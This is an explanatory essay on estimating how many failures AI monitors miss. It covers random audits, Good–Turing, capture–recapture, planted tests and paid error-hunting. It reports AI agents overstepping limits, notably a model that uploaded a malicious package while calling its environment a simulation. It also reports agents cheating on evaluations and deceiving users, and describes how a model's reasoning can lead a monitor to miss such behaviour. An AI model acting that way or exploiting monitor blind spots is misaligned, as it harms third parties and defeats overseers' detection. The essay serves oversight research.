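This matters for monitoring because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor is also a language model that reads another model's reasoning. An agent might write that the rules don't apply to its task, or that its peers need help. If the monitor treats that as a valid justification, it will classify the behaviour as normal, and detection will fail at the third point. The evidence is indirect, since METR's analysts were writing summaries rather than deciding whether to raise an alarm. OpenAI could test for this by giving its monitor the same actions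 with and without the agent's reasoning, and checking whether including the reasoning ever stops it from raising an alarm.

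## Measuring how much a monitor still misses

A monitor's alarms don't show how many failures it missed. Statisticians have several ways to estimate that number, but each relies on assumptions that can easily fail for a monitor.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a month. Reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged ones, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample of this size can easily contain no examples of a rare failure. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

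upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 conversations the limit is about 0.1%, so the monitor could still be missing 10,000 failures in ten million conversations.

This shortcut is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any sample of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no disasters in 100 operations can be fairly confident that the risk is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

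An audit also gives a lower bound on recall. If the monitor flagged 9,000 real failures in the same month and could have missed up to 10,000, its recall might be as low as 47%. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to show that the monitor missed no more than 1,000. They would need to read 30,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

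Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests of AI models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time. If it gives no harmful answers to 458 test prompts, the odds shift tenfold towards the lower rate. But if the higher rate is about one in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds only twofold. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

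The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. It also assumes that the sample comes from all the traffic, and a company may not know that some of its traffic is missing.

For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An audit of the traffic that the classifiers had screened would have included none of these exchanges.

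After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in a sample of 30 only shows that the rate of such misuse among the flagged red-teaming transcripts is probably below about 10%. Estimating how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed would require a random sample of the exchanges it didn't flag, which this review didn't include. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

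### How likely is the next failure to be a new kind?

A company may also want to know whether its list of failure types is nearly complete. Suppose it has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into types, and 30 of the incidents are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next incident is a new type ≈ incidents that are the only one of their type ÷ all incidents

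Here that is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Each of those 30 incidents has a type that appears nowhere among the other 199, so its type would have been new if the incident had come last.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely they are to find a new species, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing. A program called a fuzzer feeds random inputs to software to find faults. Böhme treats each kind of behaviour as a species, and rare species as a clue to how many remain undiscovered. If a week of fuzzing keeps turning up behaviours that occur only once, there are probably many more to find.

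A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of types still unseen:

unseen types ≥ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

If 15 types appear twice in the company's records, at least 30 more are probably missing.

Both formulas assume that future incidents will come from the same source as past ones. Fuzzers break this assumption because they favour inputs similar to those that have already produced something new. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved with more testing. The estimates may be less accurate for AI incidents, since companies keep releasing new models and giving them new tools.

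The estimate also covers only failures that somebody can detect, because the 15% is the chance that the next *recorded* incident will be of a new kind. If neither the monitor nor the staff ever notices insecure code, it will never enter the records, however common it is.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides its types. Lying about a playlist tool and lying about a calendar tool may each occur only once as separate types, but if the company combines them into "lying about tools", that type has occurred twice and the estimate falls.

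### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. This is capture–recapture, and it also works with two monitors that check the same conversations:

total failures ≈ (found by monitor A × found by monitor B) ÷ found by both

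Suppose monitor A finds 60 real failures and monitor B finds 50, with 30 in common. A found 30 of the 50 failures that B found, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all failures, there are about 100 in total. Together the monitors found 80, so about 20 got past both.

*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes how Eick and colleagues adapted capture-recapture to software inspection, where several people check the same document for defects. A high estimate of the remaining defects is a reason to inspect the document again. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low.

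The likely reason is that inspectors find the same easy defects and overlook the same hard ones, whereas the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If there were another 100 failures of a kind that neither monitor can recognise, the three counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate would still be 100.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured how much the misses of several AI-text detectors overlap. On one dataset, a detector called Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI-written texts that an open model from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-written texts and the open model catches 800. Pangram 4 then catches 768 of those and 128 of the other 200, or 896 in total. Capture–recapture gives:

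800 × 896 ÷ 768 ≈ 933

The detectors found 928 texts between them, so by this method they should have missed only about 5, but they missed 72. The researchers therefore left Pangram 4 out of their own estimate and kept two detectors whose misses were less correlated (0.27 on the same dataset, compared with 0.43 for the Pangram pair).

OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose the monitor found 40 problems and employees reported 10, all of them among the 40. The formula estimates the total as 40 × 10 ÷ 10 = 40, so the monitor seems to have missed nothing. But if employees notice only the most obvious problems, any competent monitor would find those too, and the estimate would leave out any subtler problems that both missed.

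### Four out of four

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

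Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but the sample is small. A search with 47% recall would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), so this one could have missed about as many serious incidents as it found. Staff also knew what the four incidents looked like when they designed the wider search, which makes it a better test for similar incidents than for unfamiliar ones. But it covered far more than cybersecurity tests, so it is much stronger evidence than the first search.

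### What the public incident records allow

For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR collected 44 cases in which AI agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 18 from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post), and only 2 that companies shared anonymously.

These records are useful examples but a poor basis for either estimate. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its evaluations and chose the 18 that seemed most interesting, which probably favoured unusual ones. Suppose 90 of 100 cases involve the same trick and the other 10 are each unique. Good–Turing gives a 10% chance that the next case will be new. If a researcher keeps all 10 unique cases and only 8 of the others, the estimate rises to 56%, even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.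 METR also scores the incidents by severity, on scales for overreach and deception, rather than sorting them into types.

Capture–recapture requires two searches of the same set of events. METR's evaluations and Anthropic's reports cover different events, so a lack of overlap between them could not be used to estimate how many incidents are missing. The number from Anthropic may be large simply because the company publishes more than others do.

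METR notes that no agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, is much larger. Its editors added 109 entries between February and April, which brought the numbering to 1,470 (AI Incident Database, 2026). Many were older incidents that the editors had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. For example, one editor had been searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe. Which incidents are added next therefore depends partly on which countries' news the editors search.

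MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses a language model to sort these incidents into 24 subcategories. With about 1,470 incidents, at most 23 can be the only one in their subcategory, so the Good–Turing estimate cannot exceed about 1.6%. But the model makes a closed-world assumption, like the site camera that had no label for a bulging tank. It has to put every incident in an existing subcategory, so the low estimate is not evidence that new kinds of failure are rare.

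Even with an open list of types, the count of one-off incidents would be unreliable. In MIT's pilot study, the most consistent model, Opus 4.6, gave the same classification on repeated attempts 94% of the time, while Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. If 12 of 200 incidents (6%) changed type, a count of 30 could change noticeably.

For these reasons, neither collection supports a meaningful estimate of what is missing. Comparing separate incident databases would at least show how many incidents they share, but databases that all rely on the same news reports will miss the same incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search open sources for real cases of AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals, and their results could provide a partly independent list.

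Better records would have to come from the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A complete log in which staff could add new incident types would make Good–Turing much more useful.

### Testing with planted examples

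Companies can measure recall more directly by planting failures and counting how many the monitor flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. They construct transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, such as sabotage, and run their monitors on those transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which tested whether another model could detect agents attempting a second task alongside their assigned one.

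GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the monitors from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those reach a person, since later filters may discard some. GovAI also considers OpenAI's comparison with employee reports weak evidence. It recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
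2. report what fraction of planted attacks the system sends to human reviewers;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long detection takes;
5. make planted attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted attacks, a filter passes on 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive. Then 43% of the attacks (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) lead to action. A company that published only the first figure would make its system look about twice as effective as it is. The human steps matter too, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

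Coverage has improved since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents, though "most" falls short of the figure GovAI asks for.

The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because people can only plant failures they have thought of. A planted test therefore measures recall only on those failures. *STAR* (2024) notes that red-teamers tend to favor familiar or easily exploited failures, and that their attacks reflect their own limited experience.

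Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. In such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation.

When Anthropic later ran its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the offline monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, with nothing real at risk. METR's AI analysts had similarly adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Anthropic could hardly have planted examples of this failure before anyone had thought of it, though it can now.

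One way to correct a planted test is to combine it with the other estimates. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of planted failures, and Good–Turing suggests that 15% of failures will be of new types. In the MOOD benchmark, a guard model caught an average of 31% of the failures left out of its training. If the monitor did equally well on new types, its overall recall would be:

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 31% ≈ 85%

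If half of all failures were of new types, recall would be 63%. This calculation is rough, because the 31% is an average over seven failures, with recall ranging from 0% to 83%. But the result is more realistic than the 95%.

### Paying people to find the errors

Random sampling is slow when failures are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a hate speech classifier for web pages that is right 95% of the time. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one instance of hate speech that the classifier missed.

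They therefore paid people to look for the classifier's mistakes. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted web pages they thought it would get wrong. The workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for a page the classifier got wrong. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

The first versions didn't work well. Workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are easier to find than hate speech it has missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Separating the search for missed hate speech from the search for false alarms solved much of this.

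In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted for the hate speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of a sample that the researchers spread evenly across confidence levels. For the adult content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless. The errors also formed patterns rather than being isolated cases.

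The workers deliberately chose difficult pages, so these percentages don't estimate how often the classifiers fail. Attenberg and colleagues also use "unknown unknown" for any confident error, including an unusual example of a failure the builders had anticipated. Their method is good at finding gaps but can't show how many remain.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automate the choice of what to check. In their example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats learns to rely on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog a cat. Someone who finds one such mistake should look at other pictures of white animals.

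Their method first groups the confident predictions by similarity. A person then checks one prediction from each group, and an algorithm decides which group to sample next. In simplified form, each group's score is:

score = share of checks that found an error + √(2 × ln(all checks) ÷ checks in this group)

The second term favours groups that nobody has examined much. Here is an invented example after 20 checks.

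| Group | Checks | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White animals | 10 | 4 | 1.17 |
| Black animals | 8 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Spotted animals | 2 | 0 | 1.73 |

The person should check another spotted animal next, because two checks are too few to dismiss that group. If several more checks find no errors, the algorithm will return to the white animals. The full method also accounts for the cost of each check and gives older results less weight, because each check changes what is left in a group.

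This works only if errors cluster and the data contain the features that distinguish them. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm could do better than a blind search without such features. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combines the two methods by showing paid workers simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions.

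### People miss the unexpected too

All these methods depend on people recognising a failure when they see one, and people can miss what they aren't looking for. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

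What people notice probably depends a great deal on what they have been asked to find. The radiologists were concentrating on nodules, while the workers who outperformed the machine earned money for finding surprises. This difference may explain why the radiologists' result seems to contradict the examples of those workers and of the railroad inspector who senses a defect before knowing what it is. Reviewers who check conversations against a list of 90 harms may miss the same failures as a guard model trained on that list. Asking them a more open question, such as whether anything in the conversation would worry them, may help.

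A company can also measure its reviewers by slipping a few strange failures into the audit. If they recognise only a sixth of these, as the radiologists did with the gorilla, a clean sample of 3,000 is worth only 500:

3 ÷ (3,000 × 1/6) = 0.6%

The upper limit on missed failures in ten million conversations then rises from 10,000 to 60,000. Like other planted examples, planted gorillas are limited to what somebody thinks of, but they can at least reveal a careless audit.

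### Dividing a review budget

Suppose the service with ten million conversations a month can afford 10,000 reviews. Its monitor flags 8,000 conversations, and a separate anomaly detector ranks the rest by how unusual they are. Past reviews suggest these invented yields:

| Conversations | Number | Failures | Failures of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, highest scores | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
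| Flagged, middle scores | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Flagged, lowest scores | 2,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Unflagged, most unusual | 2,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged, next most unusual | 2,000 | 20 | 10 |

A manager who wanted only to find as many failures as possible would review all the flagged conversations and the 2,000 most unusual of the rest, and would find 1,520 failures. But then nobody would review the remaining 99.9% of the traffic.

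If the company moves 1,000 reviews a month from the lowest-scoring flagged conversations to a random sample of unflagged ones, it finds only about 20 fewer failures a month. After three months, it has a sample of 3,000. If all of these are harmless, the monitor misses at most about 10,000 failures a month, assuming that reviewers recognise failures when they see them. Since the company finds about 1,500 a month, recall could still be as low as 13%. Lowering the limit to 1,000 missed failures a month would take 30 months at this rate, so a company that needs an answer sooner must pay for a larger sample.

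The other 1,000 reviews of low-scoring flagged conversations would find about 20 failures, all familiar. Reviewing the same number of the next most unusual conversations would find only about 10, but 5 of them would be unfamiliar. An unfamiliar failure is usually worth more, because staff can write a rule for it or add it to the monitor's training data. If the company values one unfamiliar failure as much as ten familiar ones, those 5 count as 50, so reviewing the unusual conversations is the better choice.

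The monthly budget is then 6,000 reviews of flagged conversations, 3,000 of unusual ones and 1,000 of random ones. If reviewers find a failure in the random sample, they can search for similar conversations and use part of the next month's budget to review them.
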